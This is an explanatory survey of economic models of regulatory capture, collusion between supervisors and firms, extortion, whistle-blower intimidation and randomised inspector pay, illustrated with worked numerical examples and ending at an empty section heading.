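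Tirole mentions only in a footnote that cost reimbursement, as a remedy, gives the firm more reason to corrupt the auditors who measure its costs, because more depends on their measurements. The model rules this out by assuming that the legislature observes the final cost without error. In practice, a government that moved from fixed prices to reimbursement might reduce the firm's stake in the regulator's report but increase its stake in the auditor's.

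Governments also have reasons unrelated to capture for offering weak incentives. A contractor that keeps all its savings may lower quality to cut costs. If customers can judge quality only after using a product, the firm maintains quality mainly to protect its reputation, and reimbursing its costs makes it cheaper for the firm to invest in that reputation. A low-powered contract is therefore poor evidence of a threat of capture unless a concern for quality can be ruled out.

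### Residents, customers and taxpayers

Suppose now that output can vary, and that the power station pollutes a town whose residents neither buy the electricity nor pay the taxes. These residents may also organise and reward the agency. In this model, their pressure on the agency adds to the utility's rather than offsetting it.

The utility wants the agency to hide proof that its costs are low, while the residents want it to hide proof that they are high. If the agency proves that the utility is inefficient, the legislature no longer has to worry about an efficient firm claiming the same terms, so it can ask for full effort. Effort lowers the cost of each unit, which makes it worthwhile to produce more, and this increases pollution. Proof of low costs does not affect the residents, since an efficient utility produces the same amount with or without it.

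Let D(q) be the damage from an output of q, and λe the residents' transfer cost, which includes the cost of organising. To stop the residents from buying silence, the legislature must also pay the agency a bonus for proving high costs:

(1 + λe)(bonus) ≥ D(output with proof) − D(output without proof)

The legislature can reduce this bonus by bringing the two outputs closer together, so it lowers output when there is proof and raises it when there is none. A larger output makes each reduction in unit cost worth more, so when there is no proof, the legislature asks an inefficient utility for more effort. That effort determines the efficient utility's rent, which therefore rises as the residents become better organised.

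The utility's influence over the agency also helps the residents. When the utility can reward the agency more easily, the legislature asks for less effort where there is no proof, so unit costs rise, output falls and the town has cleaner air. Laffont and Tirole call the utility and the residents "objective accomplices". If the residents are very well organised, the legislature may set the same output for an inefficient utility whether or not there is proof, so the agency's report no longer affects pollution.

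The result depends on how the pollution arises. Suppose output is fixed and the project is a filter, which a utility can install at a high or low cost. The residents now want as much filtering as possible, and the legislature orders more of it when it knows more about the costs. The residents therefore have no reason to pay for silence, and so no power in the model's sense. Laffont and Tirole conclude more generally that a group has more power when it gains from keeping the legislature ignorant, because an agency with hard information can sell only concealment. In another of their examples, the rich pay taxes for benefits to the poor. The legislature provides less when it doesn't know the programme's costs, so only the rich can gain from concealment.

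Electricity customers are in the same position as the poor in that example. They want a large output at a low price, and hiding evidence can only raise the price. Even if they could organise as easily as the firm, they would not bribe the agency, and the legislature would not need to change its policy because of them. The agency could not extract money from them by threatening to hide proof of high costs either, because it would lose its bonus if it carried out the threat. An agency that deals with many groups might acquire a reputation for carrying out such threats, but the model does not allow for this.

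Customers have no power in this model only in the sense that they would gain nothing by bribing the agency. They may still do well, since the legislature counts their gains in full and the voters in Peltzman's model could still reward or punish politicians at the polls. Laffont and Tirole could not reach a general answer about whether taxpayers have power. If taxpayers and customers are the same people, they have none, since they want the legislature to know the truth.

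Customers do gain influence when they compete with one another. Suppose a railway serves two groups of coal shippers with equal demand, and only the railway and the shippers know which group is cheaper to serve. If the railway identified the cheaper group truthfully, the legislature would set that group a lower price. The more expensive group can pay the railway to name it instead. The railway's managers would then have to work harder to meet the cost target, because the railway would carry more coal for the expensive group.

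The expensive group's gain from the lie is roughly proportional to the gap in prices, while the railway's penalty is proportional to that gap multiplied by the difference in cost. If the difference in cost is small, so is the penalty, and no price gap, however narrow, is safe from collusion. The best the legislature can then do is charge both groups the same price, so that the cheap group subsidises the expensive one. If the difference in cost is large enough, the penalty deters the railway from lying, and the legislature can set different prices without any special precautions. Laffont and Tirole mention captive coal shippers in the United States, who successfully fought the railways' freedom to charge different prices, as a case that might fit.

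### Closing the inefficient firm

Everything so far assumes that the country needs the electricity whatever it costs. If it can do without, the legislature can announce that it will deal only with an efficient firm. An efficient firm then earns no rent, because it would be shut down if it claimed high costs. No group gains from concealment, so the legislature does not need to pay a bonus. However, the country loses the output of inefficient firms that were still worth running.

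Closure becomes more attractive as it gets easier for groups to reward the agency. In the example, an inefficient utility working at full effort costs society $195 million, including the cost of taxation. Suppose its electricity is worth $208 million and the legislature spares any utility whose high costs the agency has proved. Closing the others gives up $13 million one time in four, or $3.25 million on average. With an incorruptible agency, keeping them open costs only $2.6 million in rents and lost effort, so the legislature does so. With λf = 1, the possibility of bribery raises that cost to $3.7 million, and the legislature closes them even though their electricity is worth more than it costs and nobody has paid a bribe.

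Laffont and Tirole consider a stricter rule that closes every inefficient firm, even when its inefficiency is proven. Letting proven cases stay open saves useful output, but if that output pollutes, the town's residents have a reason to pay to have the proof suppressed. The stricter rule removes that reason because an inefficient firm closes with or without proof.

The possibility of closure also removes the odd alliance between the residents and the utility. As the residents become better organised, keeping an inefficient utility open becomes more expensive for the legislature, which may decide to close it instead. If it does, the efficient utility loses its entire rent, so it has good reason to fear the environmentalists.

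### Who controls the legislature?

The model's most questionable assumption is that the legislature wants what is best for society. Laffont and Tirole offer three defences of it, including that a theory of agency politics is a first step towards a general theory of regulatory politics and already yields plenty of results. This is a reasonable research plan, but it gives no reason to trust those results where legislators are themselves captured.

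They also suggest counting the oversight committee as part of the agency. This works if the firm's friends sit on the committee and the chamber's other members depend on it for facts. But if pressure reaches the whole chamber, as the truckers' pressure did, the approach fails because no principal is left to design the bonus.

Their remaining defence is that the method also applies to a legislature with other aims, as long as it tries to control the outcome. The mathematics does carry over, but the prediction can reverse. Suppose that the utility pays for legislators' campaigns, and that they value a dollar of its profit at $1.30 instead of $1. In the example, this exactly offsets the cost of the taxes, so they no longer mind leaving the firm a rent. They ask every firm for full effort, let the efficient one keep $37.5 million and have no use for proof that its costs are low. Capture of the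 legislature therefore strengthens incentives, which the threat of capture at the agency weakens. An observer who sees a generous fixed-price contract cannot conclude that the regulator is safe from influence, since the firm may have influenced the legislature instead.

In Laffont and Tirole's view, a captured agency can carry out every instruction from Congress faithfully and still choose which facts Congress receives. They therefore see no conflict between capture and political scientists' finding that agencies are fairly obedient to Congress.

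In a companion paper, revised in 1989, Laffont and Tirole themselves criticized the assumption that public decision makers are benevolent. If these decision makers could be trusted, any limit on their authority would be a "self-mutilation", yet such limits are common. For example, agencies that regulate American electricity and telephone companies are not allowed to pay them public money, so prices have to cover all costs, although economists generally think that fixed costs should not affect what a customer pays for one more unit. A benevolent legislature would also not need the separation of powers, and a theory that assumes such a legislature cannot fully explain why newspapers and consumer groups watch over officials.

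The companion paper attributes the ban on public payments to distrust of the regulator. The regulator knows whether a firm's fixed cost is high or low, and can collude with the firm to exaggerate it. If the regulator may pay the firm from taxes, the price does not depend on the fixed cost. Customers therefore have no reason to investigate, taxpayers are too dispersed to do so, and the regulator always colludes. If the price has to cover the fixed cost, exaggerating it raises customers' bills, so they sometimes investigate. The regulator then lies just often enough to make investigating worth the effort.

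The ban is therefore more attractive where customers can investigate cheaply. Customers, who had no power in the first model, are now the main safeguard because they can uncover evidence themselves and take it to court. In the simplest version, a high transfer cost also favours the ban, but Laffont and Tirole warn that this effect can reverse if public auditors also check the regulator. They wonder whether such differences explain why France allowed payments to its electricity and telephone companies and the United States did not, but they offer no data to test the idea.

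The model still assumes that someone is benevolent, now the "founding fathers" who write the constitution rather than the legislature. Laffont and Tirole concede that founders may have interests of their own, and that they themselves have no fully satisfactory theory of incomplete constitutions. Tirole repeated the point in 1993, calling the methodology "unsettled" and saying this partly explained why the economics of organisation had had little impact on political science. The assumption of a benevolent principal has lasted nonetheless. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023), for example, still makes it when modelling regulators who may later take jobs in the industry.

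### How later economists used the model

In *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation*, Laffont and Tirole (1993) set the model within a general theory of how governments should deal with better-informed firms. Chapters 11 to 16 cover capture and its consequences for the organisation of government. The Nobel Prize committee (2014) credited the book with providing a unified framework that had deeply influenced how economists think about regulation.

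That praise is for a way of thinking, and it leaves open how well the model describes actual agencies. The model does fit the view that capture is a matter of degree, which Moss and Carpenter take in the conclusion to their volume on preventing capture. They reject the older view that powerful firms inevitably buy their regulators, because it lacks compelling evidence. In the model, too, influence varies continuously with the transfer cost, and a legislature can limit it, but only by giving something up.

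In his 2006 review, Dal Bó turned from the three-level model to alternatives "with a view to a richer set of positive predictions", meaning predictions about what regulators do rather than advice on how to reward them. The alternatives include models in which several parties compete to influence the same official, lobbyists persuade by supplying information, or outsiders put pressure on committee members.

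He also discusses coercion, which Laffont and Tirole leave out. In their model, the firm can only reward the agency, and because it must pay for every reward, the rent it is protecting limits what it will offer. A threat that works costs the firm almost nothing, since the firm does not have to carry it out. In the example, a bonus of $14.4 million is enough to outbid the utility, but it may not sway an official who expects the utility to ruin his career if he refuses to collude.

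## When the supervisor's information cannot be verified

The agency in Laffont and Tirole's model has hard information, which can be verified, but much of what regulators know is soft, such as an engineer's judgement that a plant could run more cheaply. Tirole wrote in 1986 that soft information "becomes useless" once the supervisor and the agent collude. Cont quotes and disputes this remark in *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information*.

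An example adapted from *Collusion and delegation under information control* (Asseyer, 2020) shows why Tirole thought so. A government wants a building that is worth $2.5 million to it. The contractor's cost is $1 million, $2 million or $3 million, each equally likely, and only he knows which. Without a supervisor, the government does best by offering $1 million, which he accepts one time in three, for an average gain of $500,000. An honest supervisor who knew the cost could set the price equal to it whenever the cost was below $2.5 million, raising the average gain to $667,000. A corrupt supervisor would name the highest price the government will pay, whatever the cost, and share the proceeds with the contractor, so the government is back to choosing a single price, as if it had no supervisor.

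Since no evidence limits what the pair can report, they send whichever report pays them most, and the principal learns nothing from it.

The supervisor becomes useful again if she knows less. Suppose she can recognise a cost of $2 million but cannot tell $1 million from $3 million. The government lets her set the price. If the contractor accepts, the government pays $2 million in total, and she keeps whatever is left after he is paid. If he refuses, she pays the government $1 million. When she knows that the cost is $2 million, she offers $2 million and earns nothing. Otherwise she offers $1 million, and is equally likely to gain or lose $1 million. On average, she breaks even and the government makes $667,000, as much as with an honest supervisor. She has no reason to raise the price in return for a bribe, because any increase reduces what she keeps by the same amount.

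A supervisor who knew the cost was $3 million would turn the job down. The scheme also requires a supervisor who can afford to lose $1 million, which rules out most public officials.

### What the supervisor does not know

Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) developed a general theory of this kind of ignorance in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*. In their model, a firm's cost per unit is either low or high. The supervisor sees a signal that makes one of the two more likely. The firm sees the same signal and also knows its true cost, while the principal sees neither the signal nor the cost.

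If the supervisor and the firm could not communicate, the principal could get the signal for free by asking both and punishing them if their answers differed. If they can communicate, the supervisor offers the firm a side contract that fixes what they will report and who pays whom. She has to write it without knowing the firm's cost.

In an invented example, the firm's cost is $10 or $20 a unit with equal probability, and the signal is right two times in three. Once the principal has q units, one more is worth 60 − 5q dollars to it. A low-cost firm can pretend to have high costs and gain $10 on every unit that the principal orders from a high-cost firm. If the principal could see the signal, it would order 4 units from a high-cost firm after a low-cost signal and 7 after a high-cost signal. The low-cost firm's rent is therefore $40 or $70, and it would pay up to $30 to have a low-cost signal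 reported as high-cost.

The principal can outbid the firm by paying the supervisor $30 if she reports a low-cost signal and the firm then admits to low costs. To recover the money, it fines her $60 if she reports a low-cost signal but the firm claims high costs. After a low-cost signal, low costs are twice as likely as high ones, so she breaks even on average.

The supervisor would gain nothing from a different lie, reporting a high-cost signal to escape the fine when the firm claims high costs. She has to write this lie into the side contract before she knows the firm's cost. Once the deal gives a firm claiming high costs an order for 7 units, a low-cost firm can gain $70 instead of $40 by making that claim, and she has to match this to keep the firm truthful. She would save $60 one time in three and pay an extra $30 two times in three, so the saving and the extra payment cancel out on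 average.

If the supervisor knew the firm's cost, she could tell this lie without leaving the low-cost firm any more rent, and the principal could never collect the fine. The principal would have to order 6 units from a high-cost firm whatever she reported. In the example, the principal earns an average of $170 with a supervisor who knows the cost, the same as with no supervisor. With a supervisor who does not know the cost, it earns $172.50, the same as with an honest supervisor.

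This assumes the supervisor does not mind risk. Like Tirole's foreman, a risk-averse supervisor wants extra pay for bearing risk, so the principal reduces the risk by bringing the two orders closer together. The more risk-averse she is, the closer both orders come to 6 units and the less her signal is worth.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that, for a risk-averse supervisor, a signal of intermediate precision is best. Better information helps the supervisor control the firm, but beyond some point it makes the supervisor harder for the principal to control. If the signal in the example were right 99 times in 100, the fine would have to be 99 times the bonus. With a perfect signal, the supervisor and the firm act as a single party that knows everything.

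### Letting the supervisor hire the agent

The principal could also contract only with the supervisor, who would then contract with the firm. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that this delegation does exactly as well as the principal contracting with both.

Under central control, a firm that refuses the side contract can still deal with the principal, so the principal can make refusing more attractive. In the model, doing so makes collusion harder to prevent. The principal's scheme relies on the supervisor's reluctance to leave the firm a larger rent. If the principal guarantees the firm that rent anyway, the supervisor loses this reason for restraint, and the pair choose whichever report pays them most. The principal therefore wants the firm to gain as little as possible from refusing, and a supervisor in charge of the contract will ensure this herself.

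Central control is better than delegation if the side contract is hard to enforce or the supervisor may well be honest, because a principal who delegates cannot benefit from either condition.

The result also depends on what the supervisor can learn. In Celik (2009), *Mechanism Design with Collusive Supervision*, she learns only which group of possible costs contains the firm's, for instance that its cost is not the lowest of three. Delegation then does worse than having no supervisor, while contracting with both parties does better. Making refusal attractive to the firm now helps, because a firm with a good alternative bargains harder and leaves the supervisor fewer profitable deals. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues let the colluders randomise their reports, and point out that Celik does not. Celik (2004), an earlier version under the same title, warns that hiring the supervisor may lower total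 welfare even when the principal gains.

Timing also matters. In both models, the supervisor accepts her contract before she and the firm can make a deal. Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari (2020), in *Consulting collusive experts*, study an expert who already knows the firm, as a regulator may know a private utility, so the two can decide together whether to accept their contracts. In the example, the supervisor would first ask the firm about its costs. If they were high, both would refuse their contracts and she would never pay the $60 fine.

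Without the threat of fines, delegating the firm's contract to the expert is always worse for the principal than having no expert. The expert pushes down the price she pays the firm and adds a margin, so the principal pays rents to both. Consulting her while contracting directly with the firm is usually still worthwhile, because the principal can then adjust what the firm gets if it refuses her deal. It may not be worthwhile when the principal wants a single indivisible item and values it very highly. If the principal contracts with both, an expert who cares about the firm's welfare is worse for the principal, because she and the firm collude more effectively.

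A regulator who has dealt with the same utility for years is more like this expert than like a supervisor who is new to the firm, so the case for letting that regulator run the whole contract is weak.

Sandeep Baliga's 1999 model directly contradicted Tirole's remark. It relies on a different obstacle to collusion, which is that bribes lose value before they reach the supervisor. If she also learns either the truth or nothing, soft information is worth as much as hard information. Cont finds that the two are no longer equally valuable when the signal can be wrong. In his model, soft information keeps some value only if bribes lose value in transfer and the signal is not too noisy. His supervisor cannot be fined, which rules out the gamble that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues use.

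| Model | What the supervisor knows | What hinders collusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baliga | The truth or nothing | Bribes lose value on the way | Soft information is worth as much as hard |
| Faure-Grimaud and colleagues | A noisy signal of one of two costs | She signs her contract without knowing the cost | Delegation does as well as central control |
| Celik | Which group of three possible costs applies | She may not know the exact cost | Only central control beats having no supervisor |
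| Mookherjee and colleagues | A partial signal | She has only a partial signal, but can talk to the firm before signing | Central control usually helps; delegation never does |

All four models need some obstacle to collusion. Tirole's remark still holds when the supervisor and the agent share everything they know and can pay each other without loss.

### Extortion and the bribe as a fine

A reward for turning down bribes can also tempt a supervisor to threaten people who have done nothing wrong. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008), in *Bribery vs. extortion*, give the example of a police officer who earns a reward for each driver caught running a red light. The reward makes her less likely to let a guilty driver go for a bribe, but more likely to accuse an innocent one.

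In their model an agent either works or shirks. Shirking always leads to a poor result, but an agent who works can also get one through bad luck. After a poor result the principal sends a supervisor, who either discovers whether the agent worked or finds nothing. She can hide evidence on her own but can't forge it. With the agent's help she can forge proof that he worked, as an officer and a drunk driver could together replace a tainted blood sample with a clean one.

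Suppose the agent gets $100 if the supervisor proves that he worked, and nothing otherwise. When she finds nothing, the two can forge the proof and share the $100. The principal can prevent this by paying her $100 for reporting that she found nothing. But if she has genuine proof that the agent worked, she can now threaten to hide it and collect the $100 herself. If nobody could forge evidence, the principal would not need to pay her for finding nothing, so this threat would not be credible.

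Extortion gives an agent less reason to work, because having proof that he worked leaves him no better off than if the supervisor had found nothing. Bribery preserves some of that incentive. If the supervisor finds nothing and splits the $100 from a forged report equally with the agent, the agent keeps $50, whereas an agent with genuine proof keeps $100. Shirkers lack proof more often than workers do, so they pay the bribe more often, and it acts as a partial fine on shirking.

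Khalil and colleagues conclude that the principal should always prevent extortion but may do better by allowing bribery. To prevent both, the principal would have to pay the agent as much when the supervisor finds nothing as when she proves that he worked, which would also reward shirkers she failed to catch.

Bribery is less fair than the comparison with a fine suggests. Under the best contract the agent always works, so the only agents who pay bribes are those who worked hard and had bad luck. The bribe still deters shirking because a shirker would expect to pay it more often.

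Allowing bribery does not help if the agent has all the bargaining power, since the bribe is then negligible. Allowing it is also unnecessary if an honest appeals process can punish extortion severely enough, but such a process may be hard to set up. Khalil and colleagues quote J. S. Furnivall's study of corruption in Burma, where people who had gained by bribery did not complain and the complaints of those who had suffered were suspected of malice. They also mention a model by Polinsky and Shavell with honest outside enforcers, in which the government may do better to tolerate extortion and fight bribery if innocent people rarely risk a false charge.

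Bargaining power matters even more in *Regulatory mechanism design with extortionary collusion* (Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2023), where the agent has a hidden cost and either side can threaten to send a damaging report. If the agent has more bargaining power, he can make the supervisor sign whatever he likes, and hiring her is pointless. If she has more, her ignorance of his cost again hinders collusion, and Mookherjee and Tsumagari construct an example in which she is worth hiring. A government may be able to shift power towards an auditor by appointing her itself instead of letting the firm choose her.

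### Why a quick response can silence informants

Many supervisors depend on informants, whom the agent may be able to punish. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models a monitor, such as a colleague or a villager, who sees corruption but cannot prove it. The agent does not see her complaint, but he sees whether the principal investigates him. If the principal investigates only after complaints, the agent can infer from an investigation that she complained. He can therefore threaten her with severe retaliation, which he never has to carry out if the threat keeps her quiet.

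In their numerical example, the agent gains 5 from corruption. He loses 10 from an investigation if he is corrupt and nothing if he is honest, and he loses 20 for each unit of retaliation he carries out. Suppose the principal investigates every complaint, and 1 percent of cases without a complaint. The agent can silence the monitor by threatening about 4 units of retaliation after any investigation. He then loses about 91 if he is investigated, which averages to 0.9 across all cases, so he is still better off being corrupt.

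The best policy in the example is to investigate half of all complaints and about 5 percent of cases without a complaint. If the agent lets the monitor complain, he faces a 50 percent chance of losing 10, which cancels his gain. If he silences her, he must be ready to retaliate about five times as often, which also cancels his gain. He therefore stays honest. Responding less sharply to complaints prevents corruption here because an investigation no longer reveals that the monitor complained.

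Neither policy produces complaints, because the monitor is afraid to speak under the stricter-looking one and has nothing to report under the other. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore suggest first setting the ratio between the two investigation rates low enough for monitors to complain, then raising both rates in proportion. In the example, a principal that investigates 10 percent of complaints and 2 percent of other cases will receive complaints. If it raises these rates to 50 and 10 percent, the complaints will stop because the corruption has stopped. If the principal also changes the ratio, a fall in complaints can be misleading, especially if some monitors make false complaints out of malice.

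The paper cites an analysis of the auction site eBay, where buyers and sellers could retaliate against bad ratings and 99.1 percent of feedback was positive. Satisfied customers could explain much of that figure. In the paper's Kenyan example, which fits the theory more closely, communities reportedly kept quiet about serious corruption in a World Bank programme for fear of losing later projects.

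A public agency could find this advice hard to follow, since it would have to investigate people nobody had accused and ignore some complaints that might be true. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest scrambling some answers when collecting them, so that even the principal cannot be sure who complained.

### Using the firm's own data

A regulator can end up serving the firm without any bribe or threat. In Agrell and Gautier's model of "soft capture", a government pays a regulator to study a firm's costs, but can see only that a study exists, not who did it or how accurate it is. The firm offers the regulator a less accurate study for free. The regulator passes it on and saves the cost of doing its own, while the firm keeps a larger information rent because the government knows less.

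Here the supervisor and the firm each do what already suits them, which Agrell and Gautier call a "congruence of interests". Unlike bribery, this does not depend on a secret promise that either side might break. No money changes hands, so raising the transfer cost or prosecuting bribery does not help.

The government could pay the regulator according to how well the resulting contract turns out. If the regulator's study is right 90 percent of the time and the firm's 70 percent, doing its own study instead of relying on the firm's raises the regulator's chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. The reward for a good outcome must then be at least five times the cost of the study. It must be larger still because the firm can no longer count on the regulator to skip the study to save money, and so has a reason to offer a bribe.

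If the firm's data are nearly as good as the regulator's, the government may do better to accept them and allow for their lower accuracy. It must still pay the regulator enough to do its own study, even though the regulator won't do one, because the firm volunteers data only to head off a more accurate study. A regulator with more expertise can therefore get better data from the firm without using that expertise.

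Agrell and Gautier's main example is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which relied on industry consultants when it regulated vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic. The consultants estimated that compliance would cost $1 billion, but it cost between $228 million and $278 million. The case shows the danger of relying on industry data, but it fits the model only loosely. In the model, the firm's study is less accurate but unbiased, whereas this estimate was far too high. The model's regulator also keeps research money for itself, while the agency may have lacked the money. Between 1971 and 2004, its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100 as the number of US workers doubled.

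Sweden's electricity regulator had to produce rules on service quality for 180 distributors. In 2001 it endorsed a voluntary scheme from their trade association that compensated customers for power cuts. When parliament pressed for independent rules, the regulator's 2005 proposal still drew on the structure and payment amounts of the industry's scheme. The distributors had not needed to pay the regulator for this, because they had already designed a scheme it could use.

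## Secret rewards and tolerated bribes

A firm that wants to bribe an inspector has to decide how much to offer. Suppose the inspector's silence is worth $1,000 to the firm. Half of all inspectors would accept a few dollars, and the other half, who have more to lose, want $800. The firm cannot tell them apart. An offer of $800 always works and leaves the firm with $200, while an offer of a few dollars works half the time and leaves it with almost $500 on average. The firm therefore makes the low offer, and half of its attempts fail even though a bribe between $800 and $1,000 would have suited both sides.

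Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, built a general theory of collusion between parties who keep secrets from each other. Tirole had assumed that side contracts waste some money. In the newer theory they cost nothing to enforce, and the secrets are the only obstacle to a deal. Laffont (1997), in *Collusion et information asymétrique*, lists three ways for a principal to prevent collusion: rewarding the supervisor, reducing the stake, or making deals harder to reach. Because secrets between the colluders make deals harder to reach, he had some hope that collusion is less serious than one might fear.

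Laffont and Martimort rule out failures caused by poor bargaining by letting a neutral go-between design the deal for the pair's joint benefit. The go-between does not know the pair's secrets and has to give them a reason to reveal them. This is a demanding test, since in the example above a go-between could name a price of $900, which every inspector would accept.

If the colluding parties' secrets are independent, they protect the principal fully from collusion, according to the literature review in *Sweet Lemons* (von Negenborn and Pollrich, 2018). But a supervisor's information is about the firm, so it is correlated with what the firm knows. Without collusion, the principal could check their reports against each other, and in theory even a slight correlation would let it do as well as if it knew everything, which Laffont calls a puzzle. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*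 (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) resolved the puzzle for a group deciding on a public good by showing that the principal has to accept some inefficiency if members can coordinate their reports.

### Paying inspectors at random

The principal can also create a secret by drawing the inspector's pay at random and telling only her the result, as Ortner and Chassang (2017) suggest in *Making Corruption Harder*.

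In their model, a plant gains π by breaking the law, for instance by dumping waste. An inspector sees what it did. If she reports it, the plant loses k in court, but she can destroy the evidence in return for a bribe. The government later detects a false report with probability q and fires her, so she loses her wage w. Lying therefore costs her qw on average, and she will lie for any bribe above that. If bribery were impossible, she would tell the truth for no wage at all. (The wage is what she loses by being fired, so it is best read as the amount by which the job beats her alternatives.)

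Suppose k is $2,000, π is $1,000 and q is 0.5. If every inspector earns the same wage, the plant can bribe one to stay silent for just over half that wage. Dumping stops being profitable only when the bribe reaches $1,000, so the wage has to be π/q, or $2,000.

Now suppose that half of the inspectors earn $2,000 and half earn nothing, and the plant doesn't know which kind it will meet. Every inspector would accept a bribe of just over $1,000, but paying it would leave the plant no profit. Only the unpaid inspectors would accept a bribe of a few dollars, so half the time the plant would lose $2,000, which again cancels its gain. The government therefore deters the crime at an average wage of $1,000.

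It can do better still by spreading wages out. Let F(w) be the share of inspectors who earn w or less. A bribe of τ works with probability F(τ/q), so a plant that dumps waste expects to make

π − k + (k − τ) · F(τ/q)

The cheapest scheme holds this at zero for every bribe up to π. Writing w for τ/q gives

F(w) = (k − π)/(k − qw), for w from 0 to π/q

In thousands of dollars, F(w) is 1/(2 − 0.5w) in the example. Half of the inspectors earn nothing and the rest earn various amounts up to $2,000. No bribe is then worth offering:

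| Bribe | Chance that it works | Average bribe paid | Average loss in court | Plant's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few dollars | 50% | about $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| $500 | 67% | $333 | $667 | $0 |
| Just over $1,000 | 100% | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

The average wage is the area above F between 0 and 2:

∫₀² [1 − 1/(2 − 0.5w)] dw = 2 − 2 ln 2 ≈ 0.614

That is $614, or 69 percent less than the fixed wage. Ortner and Chassang's general formula gives the same figure:

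(π/q) · [1 − ((k − π)/π) · ln(k/(k − π))]

They prove that the saving always exceeds 1 − π/k, so it is more than half whenever the penalty k is at least twice the gain π from the crime.

The saving comes from an information rent that, this time, the offending plant would have to pay. The plant does not know each inspector's reward, so to be sure a bribe is accepted, it must offer enough for the best-paid inspector and therefore overpay all the others.

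Ortner and Chassang compare the two-wage version to undercover policing. In Operation Ampscam, police officers in New York City posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who offered them bribes to approve poor work. A contractor who suspects that some inspectors are police can either offer a very large bribe or risk arrest, and the arrests suggest that some contractors took the risk.

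### When random pay backfires

In this example, inspectors who earn the same are equally willing to lie. In reality, some are more honest or more afraid than others, so a would-be briber already has to guess what bribe an inspector would accept. Ortner and Chassang describe this reluctance as a private cost of lying, on top of the risk to the inspector's wage. When inspectors differ in this way, randomizing their pay can help the offender.

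Suppose that reluctance varies between $0 and $2,000 and that highly reluctant inspectors are the most common, so that the share with a reluctance below x dollars is (x/2,000)². If all inspectors earn $1,000, lying costs each of them $500 plus her reluctance. The offender's best bribe is $1,500, which works on the quarter of inspectors whose reluctance is below $1,000. If half of them instead earn nothing and half earn $2,000, the average wage is the same, but the same bribe works on 56 percent of the unpaid inspectors and 6 percent of the well-paid ones, or 31 percent overall. A crime worth $1,850 becomes profitable because more inspectors start accepting the bribe when their pay is cut than stop accepting it when their pay is raised.

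If mildly reluctant inspectors are the most common, the result reverses and random pay is better for any given budget. Ortner and Chassang also find that some randomness helps if the best bribe under a fixed wage is at most half the loss from conviction, a condition that doesn't require knowing the whole distribution. They show that, for many distributions, a government with a small budget is more likely to meet this condition, because low wages lead to low bribes.

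### What reports of crime reveal

If a government doesn't know how reluctant its inspectors are to take bribes and tries random pay, the total number of crime reports is a poor guide to the effect, because a report requires both a crime and an inspector who refused a bribe.

In the case where all inspectors are equally willing to lie, if each earns $1,500, every plant dumps waste, pays a bribe of just over $750 and keeps almost $250. The government receives no reports. If it instead pays three quarters of the inspectors $2,000 and the rest nothing, it spends the same amount and no plant dumps waste, but it still receives no reports. Ortner and Chassang prove that a policy change can move reports and crime in the same direction or in opposite directions. They cite a study of India in the 1990s, where having more women in local government led to more reports of crimes against women while the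 crimes themselves became less common.

The government can learn whether to widen or narrow the gaps between inspectors' wages by comparing how often inspectors on different wages report crime. Plants don't know what each inspector earns, so they commit the same offences and offer the same bribes to all of them. Any difference in reports therefore reflects how often inspectors refuse. Suppose that most inspectors earn $1,000 and report a crime in 3 percent of inspections, while a few who earn $500 do so in 2 percent and a few who earn $1,500 do so in 10 percent. If plants behaved as before, an equal mix of the low and high wages would produce reports in 6 percent of inspections. That is more than 3 percent, so moving some inspectors from the middle wage to the extremes would make bribes fail more often and reduce crime. If the best-paid inspectors reported crime in only 3.5 percent of inspections,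 the mix would produce reports in 2.75 percent, and the government should narrow the gap instead.

The rule works only for small changes, because plants will eventually adjust their bribes. It also assumes that an inspector's honesty depends only on her own incentives. If inspectors resent unequal pay and become easier to bribe as a group, the comparison leaves out that effect.

Reports of crime become useless if the plant and the inspector bargain before the crime, as they might if they meet often. The plant then commits the crime only if the inspector agrees to hide it, so nobody reports a crime. The government has to count reports of attempted bribery instead.

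### Keeping the reward secret

Random pay works only if inspectors cannot prove to the plant what they earn. An inspector's word alone is not convincing, because a badly paid inspector would also want the plant to think she is expensive to bribe. A contract or payslip would prove her pay, so Ortner and Chassang suggest using rewards that seldom appear in a contract, such as promotions and discretionary bonuses. The principal could abuse these rewards, however. The government must also commit to paying a mixture of wages, because it will be tempted to promise one and then pay everyone the low wage. It can do this by fixing the total budget first.

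They think it may be more practical to vary q, the chance of catching a lie. Checking some inspectors' work more closely than others' affects the plant's calculation in the same way as varying w, since only qw matters, and it doesn't hurt honest inspectors. Pay could also depend on facts the plant doesn't know, such as an inspector's diplomas or how many crimes she has reported before.

### Lemons

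In Ortner and Chassang's model, the government controls only the inspector's pay. A legislature that regulates a utility also controls what the utility earns, and von Negenborn and Pollrich show that this additional control makes secret randomness much more powerful. Their scheme randomises payments to both the supervisor and the agent, and tells only the supervisor the result.

Secret rewards rely on the problem that George Akerlof found in the used-car market, where a buyer has to wonder why the owner is willing to sell. Suppose that a false report will cost the supervisor between $0 and $1,000. The principal draws the amount at random, tells only her, and sets the agent's pay so that the lie is worth one and a half times her cost to him. Every lie would therefore leave the pair better off. But if the agent offers $600, she accepts only when her cost is below $600. Her cost is then $300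 on average, so the lie is worth an average of $450 to him, which is less than the $600 he offered. Every other offer also loses money, so they never make a deal.

Von Negenborn and Pollrich prove that with such a scheme the principal can achieve anything it could achieve if the supervisor's information were public, without paying her anything extra on average. This holds even if she knows everything the agent knows. Such a supervisor was useless in the soft-information models of the previous section, where the principal could not create secrets of its own. The result requires an agent who cares only about his average payment. A firm that fears large losses would be less willing to accept the gamble.

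The scheme somewhat resembles ordinary auditing. The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme, for example, audits some grant recipients because their figures look odd and others as part of a periodic check, without telling recipients why they were chosen. But ordinary auditing lacks the carefully matched payments that the theory requires.

### Poker against bribery

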